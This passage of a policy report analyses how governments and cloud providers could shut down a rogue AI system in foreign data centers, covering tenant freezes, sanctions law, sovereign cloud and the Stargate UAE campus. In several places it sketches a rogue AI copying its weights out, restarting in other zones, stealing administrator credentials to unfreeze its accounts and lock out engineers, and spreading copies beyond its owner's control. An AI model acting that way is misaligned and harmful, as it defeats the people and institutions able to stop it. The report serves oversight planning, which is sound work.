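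Daejeon is in some ways a better guide to a government shutdown than the Gulf, because staff deliberately switched off most of the systems while they still worked. A clean shutdown would avoid the soot that added to the delay in Daejeon, but operators would still have to restart systems in the right order, which they may not have written down. For example, a payment system may depend on a login service on another server, which in turn depends on a directory on a third. A shared site's machines might be back on within hours, but the site would probably take days to return to normal.

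The fire also shows that tenants' losses depend heavily on decisions they made years earlier. Most of the ministries' data survived because someone had paid for a copy elsewhere. A government that closed a commercial cloud site would have no quick way to learn which tenants, including hospitals, had outside copies.

### The 2011 raid on DigitalOne

Even a small seizure can harm lawful tenants if the officers can't tell whose machines they are taking. On June 21, 2011, FBI agents entered a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents were interested in one client, but they took three whole racks of equipment that served dozens of others.

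The raid interrupted the websites of Curbed Network, a publisher of property and restaurant news, and the bookmarking service Pinboard. Instapaper, an app for saving articles, lost a server but stayed online because its other servers were elsewhere. DigitalOne's website also went down, which made it harder for customers to find out what had happened.

The agents had a warrant and a suspect, but only the hosting company could have matched the suspect to a particular server. Investigators often avoid asking for that help because they fear that the host or an employee will warn the target. That fear is reasonable with a bulletproof host, but failing to ask an honest one harms people who have done nothing wrong.

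### How a provider can shut off one tenant

A cloud provider can avoid most of this damage because its control plane records which customer is using each machine. The provider can use software to stop one customer's machines while neighboring servers keep running. Doing this well against a rogue AI requires several steps in a sensible order.

| Step | What the provider does | What can happen without it |
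|---|---|---|
| Identify | Matches the suspicious activity to one or more accounts | It stops the wrong customer |
| Freeze | Blocks those accounts from starting machines in every region | Software restarts the AI in another zone |
| Isolate | Cuts the machines' network connections | The AI copies its weights elsewhere |
| Stop | Saves evidence if there is time, then switches the machines off | The AI keeps computing |
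| Lock storage | Blocks access to saved weights and backups in every region | Somebody restarts the AI later |

Software can do the freezing and isolation within seconds, and the provider should finish both before it stops anything. Otherwise, an automatic rule in the customer's account could replace the stopped machines in another zone before an engineer noticed.

Identifying the AI's accounts is likely to take the longest. Suppose a hospital reports an attack from a particular internet address. Cloud providers reassign addresses constantly, so the hospital also has to give the exact time. The provider can then find the account that held the address. But a rogue AI might use a dozen accounts, some stolen from real businesses. The provider would have to look for links between accounts, such as shared passwords, shared payment details or traffic between their machines. If the customers had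 encrypted their data with keys the provider doesn't hold, it could not read the data to confirm its suspicions.

Shutting down a single tenant can also harm a legitimate customer whose account was stolen. If a rogue AI were running on 20 AI servers rented through a shipping company's account, freezing the whole account would stop the company's ordinary systems too. The provider could stop only the 20 servers and cancel the stolen credentials, but it would have to be sure that the AI hadn't created others. A careful provider might isolate the whole account for an hour, check it with the company's engineers, and restore the legitimate parts one at a time.

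Resellers complicate the search further. AWS can see that Grafana Labs rents a group of machines, but Grafana Labs knows which of its customers uses each one. If the rogue AI were a reseller's customer, an order to AWS could shut down all the reseller's other customers too. The order should go to the company that can tell its customers apart and is closest to the AI. AWS would need to act only if that company refused or took too long.

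Data centers that specialize in AI make it easier in some ways to shut down one customer without affecting others. Customers often rent eight-chip AI servers whole, so stopping one rarely affects another tenant on the same machine, whereas DigitalOne's customers shared racks. But AI companies also serve many customers from a single model. If the problem were the model rather than one customer's use of it, its owner would have to withdraw it from everyone. A bank that used the model to answer customers would lose that service, though its records and payments would stay online.

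### When the provider can't find the account

If the provider knows that a rogue AI is somewhere in a region but not which account it uses, it could stop all customers there from starting new machines without closing the site. A fault in Tokyo in November 2026 had a similar effect. AWS reports that for about three hours customers had trouble starting new machines, mainly in one zone, while machines that were already running kept working. Services that relied on starting new machines suffered, and connection problems continued for almost three hours more. A deliberate freeze would still cause far less harm than a power cut, and it would stop the AI from expanding while engineers searched for it.

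The provider could also switch off only the machines with AI chips. Bank records and hospital bookings mostly run on ordinary servers, so most would keep working. A large AI model could not run usefully on those servers, although a small one might. Switching off only the AI machines works best if they have their own halls and circuit breakers, as they increasingly do.

Suppose a region has 100,000 servers in three zones, 2,000 of them with AI chips, and a rogue AI uses ten of those 2,000, spread over all the zones. These invented numbers illustrate how quickly the harm to bystanders grows.

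| What the authority shuts off | Other servers stopped for each one the AI uses | Does it stop the AI in this region? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own accounts | Almost none | Yes, if the provider finds all of them |
| Every server with AI chips | 199 | Yes, unless a small model can use ordinary servers |
| One whole zone | About 10,000 | No |
| Two whole zones | About 10,000 | No |
| The whole region | 9,999 | Yes |

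The second measure would shut off about a fiftieth as many of other tenants' servers as closing the region would. The difference for the public would be even greater, because most of the servers that hospitals and banks rely on would stay on. The measure still requires the provider's cooperation, or at least a floor plan that shows which breakers supply which halls. The police could ask for such plans in advance.

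None of these measures works if the rogue AI has stolen an administrator's credentials, because it could then unfreeze its accounts or hide machines from the inventory. A fault like the one in Tokyo could also slow commands to stop machines, because those commands pass through the same kind of software. The provider would then need a way to cut off a rack or a hall by hand, without the control plane. If the provider had not prepared one, a state might have to choose between letting the AI run and closing the region.

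### Preparing bystanders before a shutdown

A government could reduce the harm of closing a site by requiring essential services to keep a working copy in another region. MongoDB's experience suggests that this works, and Careem showed that even a business without a running copy elsewhere can move quickly if it has planned the move. But a second set of machines can nearly double a customer's bill, although a smaller standby system that grows in an emergency costs less.

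Many countries have only one region from a given provider, so the second copy may have to go abroad. Rules on where banks and public bodies may keep their data can prevent this. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters says Gulf customers now ask about a "digital embassy", which lets a country's cloud services move abroad in an emergency while its own rules still apply to them. Banks would need their regulators to approve such a move.

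Helping some tenants prepare to move their systems abroad would protect them from a shutdown, but it would weaken the host state's control over other tenants. A tenant that can leave overnight can also leave to avoid a legal order, and a government that helps its banks move will find it harder to object when others follow. The state could limit prepared moves to a list of essential services and give no automatic right to move AI systems that run on large numbers of chips.

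Giving bystanders notice creates a similar problem. Customers in Bahrain who used their three weeks' notice saved their data, but a public warning that a region was about to close would also give a rogue AI time to leave. A government that expects to need a sudden shutdown therefore has to make hospitals and payment companies keep their copies up to date at all times, because it could not safely warn them on the day.

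## How home countries reach data centers abroad

A host state usually needs the cloud provider's help to switch off one customer's machines while leaving the rest of a data center running. But the provider may answer to another government, which can give it instructions without asking the host. Microsoft, an American company, faced three disputes in 2025 over governments' reach into other countries through its services. The chief prosecutor of an international court lost his email after American sanctions, an Indian oil refiner lost its Microsoft services after European sanctions, and French senators asked whether American authorities could read data stored in France.

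A home government may press a company to hand over data, stop serving a customer, or switch off machines. People often call all three a "kill switch", but American law clearly grants only the first two powers. Congress has written no statute for the third, though parts of other laws come close to granting it.

### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offences. On February 6, 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Trump issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order bars American people and companies from providing financial,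 material or technological services to anyone sanctioned under it. Violators risk 20 years in prison or a million-dollar fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info.

In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended services to the court itself. Neither account gives the date of the cutoff, which could have come anywhere from days to three months after the order.

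Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, telling British MPs that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's. When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and had cut Khan off, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologized and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Both the ICC and Microsoft had the technical means, since a customer's administrators and the provider can each disable a user.

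The American order made it a crime to provide services to Khan. It did not mention email, so Microsoft and the court had to work out which services to stop. If Khan had been renting AI servers in Amsterdam from an American company, the same order would probably have ended his access without any Dutch official taking part.

The Dutch government could do little to get the account back. Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade* reported that members of parliament asked whether Dutch citizens might lose Microsoft and bank accounts in the same way. Ministers talked to service providers to discourage overcompliance, or cutting off more than the sanctions require. No Dutch or EU measure forbade Microsoft to obey this order.

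### Sanctions on the whole court

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC). When it sanctioned four of them on August 20, 2025, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave companies until September 19 to wind down their dealings with them. On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself and gave companies 180 days. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* describes the licenses announced with these sanctions, including General License 14, which permits services for communicating over the internet, such as email, web hosting and video calls.

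The American government can therefore choose how much of a customer's computing a sanction stops, and when. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown, thinks the email license is an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for independence from American technology. But the license may not protect everything the court needs. The court's prosecutors keep evidence in RelativityOne and eVault, two cloud services from American firms, and a license about communications less obviously covers a database of evidence.

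American sanctions can shut down a host that has no American owner. In August 2026 the State Department listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, as a terrorist organization, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy had not listed it. Cybernews reports that the collective immediately lost its PayPal account, its domain name and its account with an Italian bank, and announced days later that it was closing, citing the legal and financial risk to people close to it. The United States was neither the home state nor, as far as the reports show, the host. It had leverage because the collective depended on companies that needed access to the American financial system.

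### Nayara Energy

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and on July 22 Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including email. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, before the court ruled on the merits.

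Nayara correctly argued that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. The sanctions were European, Microsoft is American, and India does not recognize other governments' unilateral sanctions. But EU asset freezes forbid making economic resources available to a listed company, and they apply to any firm's business done at least partly in the EU. Microsoft runs much of its international business from Ireland. After restoring the services, Microsoft said it was in talks with the European Commission about continuing them.

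India had an advantage in this dispute that the Netherlands lacked in the ICC dispute. An Indian court could give orders to Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and no American law required the suspension. Sanctions imposed by a company's home state are much harder for a local court to overcome, because the company's executives could go to prison for obeying the court.

The suspension also put pressure on a customer whose main business does not run on Microsoft's machines. A refinery can keep processing oil while its staff look for another email service, but an AI company that rented its computing from the same provider would have no product to sell until it found other chips.

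### Data stored in France

The French case concerned a risk rather than an actual cutoff or demand. On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Asked by a senator, he said he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

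The US CLOUD Act lets American courts order a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the statute behind the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress amended that statute through the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

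The act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but France does not, so a provider with a French customer would have to rely on the general principle that American courts weigh conflicts with foreign law.

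France and the EU can make it illegal to comply with an American warrant, but a provider may still comply. The EU's data protection regulation recognizes a foreign court's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider that received an American warrant could therefore break European law by obeying it and American law by refusing. An American provider would have reason to obey, because its headquarters, most of its executives and a large part of its revenue are in the United States.

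Encryption offers better protection. If only the customer holds the keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt them. This works well for stored records but less well for an AI model in use, because ordinary chips need the weights in readable form while they compute.

If a rogue AI were running on an American company's servers in France, investigators could use a warrant under the CLOUD Act to get account records, payment details and logs without a French police raid. Those records could help them trace the AI, but it would keep running while they read them.

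### Can a home state order machines off?

| What the government wants | Main American law | Effect on an AI system on an American company's servers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CLOUD Act, 2018 | Investigators get logs and stored files, and the system keeps running |
| No service for a customer | IEEPA sanctions; export controls | The system stops if the customer who runs it is cut off and has no other machines |
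| Machines switched off | No dedicated statute | Depends on an untested use of emergency powers, a court order or the company's consent |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the closest thing to a power to order machines off. It lets the president "direct and compel", as well as prohibit, the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Government lawyers could argue that this includes servers that a foreign customer rents from an American company. The argument would be weaker if the company were running its own model in its own building abroad, with no foreign customer involved. The law also requires an emergency that comes at least in large part from outside the United States, and a rogue AI that escaped from a laboratory in California would not clearly qualify.

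Sanctions on the AI system itself could also fail because a court might not treat it as property. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that IEEPA did not cover the parts of the program nobody could alter or control, because they were not property. The company that trained an escaped AI system would still own it on paper, but its copies might be equally beyond anyone's control. The Treasury would have a stronger legal case if it sanctioned the front company that rents the servers or the cryptocurrency accounts used to pay for them.

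Export controls govern the transfer of chips, software and technology. The government can refuse a license for new chips or attach conditions to it, such as requiring the buyer to shut down on request. Such a condition provides an off switch only if it was negotiated in advance. The law on model weights has changed more than once. According to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), the Biden administration created the first export control on advanced weights, and the government rescinded it in May 2025. Even so, a June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

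A company can often do more under its own contract than the state can under a statute. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians, and Microsoft's outside lawyers found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. No government had ordered the cutoff. If an American official told a cloud provider that a rogue AI was using its machines in Frankfurt, the provider could suspend the account under its terms of service while lawyers were still discussing IEEPA.

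### How a provider runs machines in another country

Microsoft could do this from the United States because its engineers, like its customers, manage cloud machines through the control plane. Suppose a firm in Lyon starts a server in a Paris region:

1. An identity service checks the user's credentials and permissions.
2. The region's control plane picks a physical machine with room to spare.
3. Software on that machine creates the virtual server and connects its disks, network and encryption keys.
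4. The system records which account is using the server, so that the provider can bill for it.

The provider's engineers can also stop the server remotely. They have wider permissions than any customer and can suspend an account in every region at once. Some providers let only staff in particular countries approve such actions, but a command sent from one continent can usually take effect on another within seconds.

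Providers design servers to keep running when the control plane that manages them fails, which is why servers in the undamaged zone of Amazon's Emirati region kept working after the drone strikes. If someone cuts the cables between the region and the company's headquarters, the servers stay on and the home state can no longer shut them down remotely.

The host state and the home country could interfere with each other's efforts to stop a rogue AI. Host-state police would have reason to cut the AI's network before its power. But if they cut every line, engineers in the home country could no longer shut the machines down remotely, and the police would have to find the right breakers to cut the power themselves. A better plan would leave one management line open and block all other traffic, which requires a list of the lines, an engineer on site, or both.

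The remote connection would also have to be secure against the AI. The credentials that let an American engineer stop servers in Frankfurt would also let a thief start them. A rogue AI that stole those credentials would gain machines in every country where the provider operates, and it could lock out the engineers. Giving a home state wider remote access therefore increases the damage that one stolen account can do.

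### Who runs data centers outside the United States

How much this reach matters depends on how many foreign data centers American companies run. Richardson and colleagues based their estimate of about half, cited earlier, on 775 data center projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about computing projects in each of 193 countries, and used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries and recorded 26 variables for each project, including its operator, its price and any reported delays. People checked every entry before adding it. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

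The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. A simple count of sites would treat a small university machine room the same as a billion-dollar campus, so the study compared computing capacity. Most projects don't publish how many chips they have, so it used reported investment as a proxy.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
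|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Companies from other countries ran most of the remaining projects but accounted for almost none of the money. The projects in the sample total $360 billion, some of it for sites not yet built. The researchers applied their 48% to computing outside the United States, using an industry estimate that 54% of all computing is inside the country. American authorities would then have a legal claim on 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of the total. The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centers.

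The largest weakness, which the researchers point out, is that 36% of the investment has no known operator. If American companies ran all of it, their share abroad would rise to 84% and the global figure to 93%. If they ran none of it, the 76% figure would not change. But the sample could also be skewed toward American projects, because it relies on public reports and Chinese projects are poorly documented. Money is an imperfect measure too, since large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary by country.

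The word "operator" also covers companies with different powers. Equinix, which the researchers list among American operators, mostly rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. It could cut off a customer's electricity but could not log in and stop one program. Microsoft or Amazon could do either in its own buildings. The 76% is therefore best read as the share of computing where the American government would know which company to contact, and that company could stop a single AI system in only part of that share.

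Chinese law also compels companies to share data they hold abroad with the state, but Chinese operators account for little of the sample's investment outside China. Their customers are mostly in Africa and South Asia. In Bangladesh and Zambia, for example, a request to stop an AI system might have to go through Beijing.

### How host states have responded

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws it lists. The EU has used it against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, but the US order against the ICC is not on the list. Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures* reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute a "nuclear option" but had asked Brussels to prepare it. On October 19 a Commission spokesperson said it was still "on the table", according to News' *EU weighs activating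 blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026). In November, Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the Commission to activate it before the American license runs out.

Experience with the Iran sanctions suggests what activation would achieve. In November 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions, Telekom Deutschland ended the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. Bank Melli sued, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered the cutoff. If the evidence suggested that a company was complying with the sanctions, the company had to prove that it had another reason for ending a contract. But the court let judges consider how much the company stood to lose by defying the sanctions. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United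 States.

An American cloud provider would be in an even harder position. The statute binds its European subsidiaries but not the parent company, whose engineers can reach the machines. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by a Palestinian human rights group that wants the EU to use the statute, concedes that member states have applied it rarely and in different ways.

Other responses change who controls the data centers. The French state asks for the SecNumCloud label when its agencies store sensitive data. The label caps the stake of any single shareholder from outside the EU at 24% and the combined stake of all such shareholders at 39%. American providers responded by licensing their software to local firms. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud services from French data centers, and the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which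 does the same with Google's.

Buyers call many different arrangements "sovereign cloud", and American authorities would keep different amounts of control under each.

| Arrangement | Who can log in as administrator | What the American government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of an American provider | The provider's staff in several countries | Have the provider suspend a customer within minutes |
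| Separate region run by the provider's European subsidiary | Staff in the EU | Order the parent to instruct them, which could put them in breach of EU law |
| Local firm running American software | The local firm's staff | Stop updates and support, which would take months to cause serious trouble |
| Servers that can run disconnected | The customer's staff | The same |
| Local firm with its own software | The local firm's staff | Sanction the firm, or withhold new chips |

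A contract can't change what American law requires of an American company. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that it had set up a governance structure in the EU to scrutinize such decisions. Those promises would give a customer time. He also mentioned Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can do some kinds of work while disconnected for a period. It protects customers better because the machines are on their own premises.

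Leaving an American provider completely takes a long time. The ICC announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package developed by a German state-owned company, but months later the court was still working with Microsoft. Canada has committed $2 billion to "sovereign" AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies run key facilities, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. Richardson and colleagues describe a trade-off, since the foreign firms that expose a country to outside control also tend to build the best data centers for AI. In their data, every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs, so even a locally owned site would depend on American export policy for replacement chips.

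### A second switch, or a weaker first one

A cloud provider's home country has an advantage over the host country's police in stopping a rogue AI. One order to the company can cover its machines in thirty countries at once, including countries whose governments are slow to act or don't believe the warning. An AI system that spread copies across several of the provider's regions could stay ahead of separate national raids, but suspending its accounts would stop all the copies at once, provided the company cooperates and can find the accounts.

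The host state's and home state's powers to stop an AI system are less independent than they look. If the host would stop a dangerous system in time in 60% of cases and the home state in 50%, at least one of them would do so in 80% of cases, provided their failures were unrelated. But both governments would probably get their warning from the same company, and both would need its engineers to find the system. If the company hid the problem or had not noticed it, both would fail.

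The host keeps its basic powers whoever owns the building. American law can't prevent Dutch police from entering a data center in Amsterdam or a Dutch utility from cutting its power. But the host can lose the ability to shut down one AI system without shutting down the rest of the site. If the home state regarded the system as a strategic asset, or had sanctioned the host's government, it could tell the provider not to help. The host would then have to choose between shutting down the whole site and leaving the system on. American-run campuses in the Gulf raise the same problem on a larger scale.

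A home state could also try to break into the machines remotely if no company of its own ran them. Kurosaki describes wide disagreement among governments about whether that is legal. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computers on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. Most Western governments require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided a clear position. Switching off someone's servers is a loss of function, so the Western majority would probably count it as a violation, even when the target was a rogue AI. An order to the company that runs the servers raises fewer objections, because its engineers already have permission to access them.

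Each time a home state uses this power for political ends, it becomes less likely to have the power later. Khan's mailbox posed no danger to anyone's computers, but his loss of access to it helped persuade the court and some governments to look for systems that Americans can't turn off. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly instructed American diplomats to push back against talk of a kill switch, which suggests that Washington sees the commercial damage. If Europe moved its AI computing to locally run sites, an American warning about a rogue AI there would have to go through a European ministry first.

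Buyers of sovereign cloud services don't have to eliminate the foreign provider's power to shut down servers entirely. They mainly fear that a foreign government will read their data or cut off their email. A contract could put encryption keys and ordinary office services under local control, while letting the provider stop servers with AI chips in an emergency that both governments had defined in advance. The host would keep the right to restart the servers after an inspection, so in a false alarm or a politically motivated shutdown it would lose hours of computing but no records.

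## The American-run AI campus in the United Arab Emirates

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt AI data center that an Emirati company is building near Abu Dhabi for American companies to run. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the host state. The United States is the home state of the companies that will operate the machines, and it decides who may buy the chips. Each government therefore has its own ways of stopping an AI system there. The two governments have published terms on who may use the computers, but those terms don't cover who may order them switched off.

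### What is being built

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, which President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would hold five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build the campus and run it with several American companies. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Stargate cluster, with chips from Nvidia. Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

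| Part of the project | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First block of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Due to open in 2026, and nearly finished in October |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Belongs to a $30 billion phase that began construction in 2025 |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | On paper, and likely to move to several other sites |

El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state AI company as saying that work on the site never stopped during the war with Iran. The partners do not appear to have announced that the first block is running, so the campus probably has no working capacity yet.

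The war has changed the plan for the rest. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials began a review soon after Iran's attacks on Gulf states, which included the March strikes on Amazon's data centers. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. Four of Reuters' sources expect a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, air defenses and extra backup power. G42 told Reuters work was progressing as planned.

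Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in it.

### The terms on chips and customers

The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing for American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments agreed to strengthen customer identity checks and prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to buyers the United States has not approved. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

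The US government enforces its side mainly through export licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, decides whether a company may ship advanced chips to a particular buyer abroad. In 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42. The chips at Abilene use 130 kilowatts per rack of 72. If G42's chips draw about as much power, they would need 63 megawatts, or about a third of the first block.

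In July 2026 BIS replaced this kind of approval with a standing one. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless every end user is on an approved list:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.
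- G42 and its cloud company Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027.

To keep their status after that date, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS, which has 30 days to decide. The rule does not define a US company. Export control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition. Meeting it might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American buyer, or putting the sensitive parts of G42 under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

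The deadline is a bigger threat to G42 than to Stargate. The approvals for OpenAI and Oracle have no expiry date, so both companies could probably keep importing chips for their own use after April. G42 would lose the right to add chips for its other customers without a license.

Losing an approval also doesn't disable chips that are already installed. American rules cover exports and transfers, so G42 could keep running its chips, though it would need permission to sell them to another Emirati company. However, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that General Prohibition 10 still applies. This rule forbids anyone to use, repair or service a controlled item while knowing that its export involved a violation. If BIS found that G42 had obtained chips by deception, American engineers would have to stop maintaining them.

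A second rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A finished Stargate UAE would have the equivalent of more than a million, so its operators could exceed the limit by giving these companies less than a tenth of a percent of its computing. Operators already serving such companies must get a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS will review applications case by case, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports.

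The November rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on exporting advanced model weights, so the US government's ongoing control over the site comes mostly through hardware.

### Who can stop the machines

| Who | What they can do | How soon it stops a model |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati state | Cut power, gas or network lines, or send in police | Seconds to hours |
| US government | Give orders to OpenAI and Oracle | Minutes after the company complies |
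| US government | End chip approvals | Years, if the installed chips keep working |
| OpenAI | Withdraw its own model | Minutes |
| Oracle | Shut down servers through its control plane | Minutes |
| G42 | Shut off power and cooling in the buildings | Minutes to hours |

The Emirati government has more control over its data centers' power supply than Texas does. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes how state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Two of them, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centers. A Texas data center with its own turbines can keep running after the grid operator disconnects it, but Abu Dhabi could still cut off power to a campus that left the grid, because the state owns the gas as well as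 the grid and the new plant. Backup generators would delay a shutdown until their fuel ran out.

Each extra site in the revised plan will need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Separating them this way is sensible protection against drones, but it also means a government that wanted to shut everything down would have to act at several places at once, some of them underground.

Seizing the equipment would take longer than cutting its power. The UAE's constitution allows the state to take private property only in the public interest, under a law and with just compensation. An order to close the site for a few days would be easier to defend than a seizure.

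Sheikh Tahnoun could shut the site down very quickly, because he is responsible for national security and also controls the company that owns it. He would not need a warrant to tell his own managers to cut the power. But he would lose money and standing, so an independent regulator might act on weaker evidence than he would.

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the Emirati government, wants data centers protected as "sovereign assets", with the protection extending to "every vendor with remote access to its systems" (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)). He was talking about attackers, but OpenAI or Oracle would also use these remote connections to carry out an American order, so tighter Emirati control over them would weaken the United States' hold on the campus.

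### When only one government wants a model stopped

In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Suppose two years from now an OpenAI model at Stargate UAE does much of ADNOC's planning. American evaluators find evidence that the model has been copying itself to machines outside OpenAI's control, and the US government wants every copy stopped. Emirati officials think the evidence is weak and want to keep the model.

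| Within | The US government could | The Emirati government could |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Have OpenAI stop the model remotely and lock its files | Cut the remote connections, put police in the halls and keep the power on |
| A month | End chip approvals, stop American repairs and freeze Emirati assets | Run the site with G42's engineers, try to copy the model, and threaten its investments and military cooperation |
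| A year | Withhold replacement chips and newer models | Buy chips elsewhere and switch to another model |

The outcome of the first day would depend on which side acted first. If OpenAI cooperated with the US government, its engineers could stop the model before anyone in Abu Dhabi knew there was a dispute. Emirati police could then occupy the data halls, but no model would be running on the servers. If OpenAI refused, the US government would need a court order or an untested use of emergency powers, which would give the Emiratis time to prepare.

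If Emirati officials instead heard about the order early and cut the lines that OpenAI and Oracle use to manage the machines, the copies already loaded into the chips would keep running, and a local cable could still connect them to ADNOC. But a restarted server normally has to fetch an encryption key before it can load the model again. If the keys were in the United States and 1% of servers restarted each week, about 4% of the copies would be lost after a month and 41% after a year.

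G42's engineers would therefore try to copy the weights out of a running server's memory. A skilled team with physical possession of the machines and weeks to work might succeed, unless the chips also encrypt their memory. The American order would then have led people who doubted the model was dangerous to make a copy of it that OpenAI couldn't withdraw. So OpenAI should stop the model and lock its storage in one step, before the US government announces anything.

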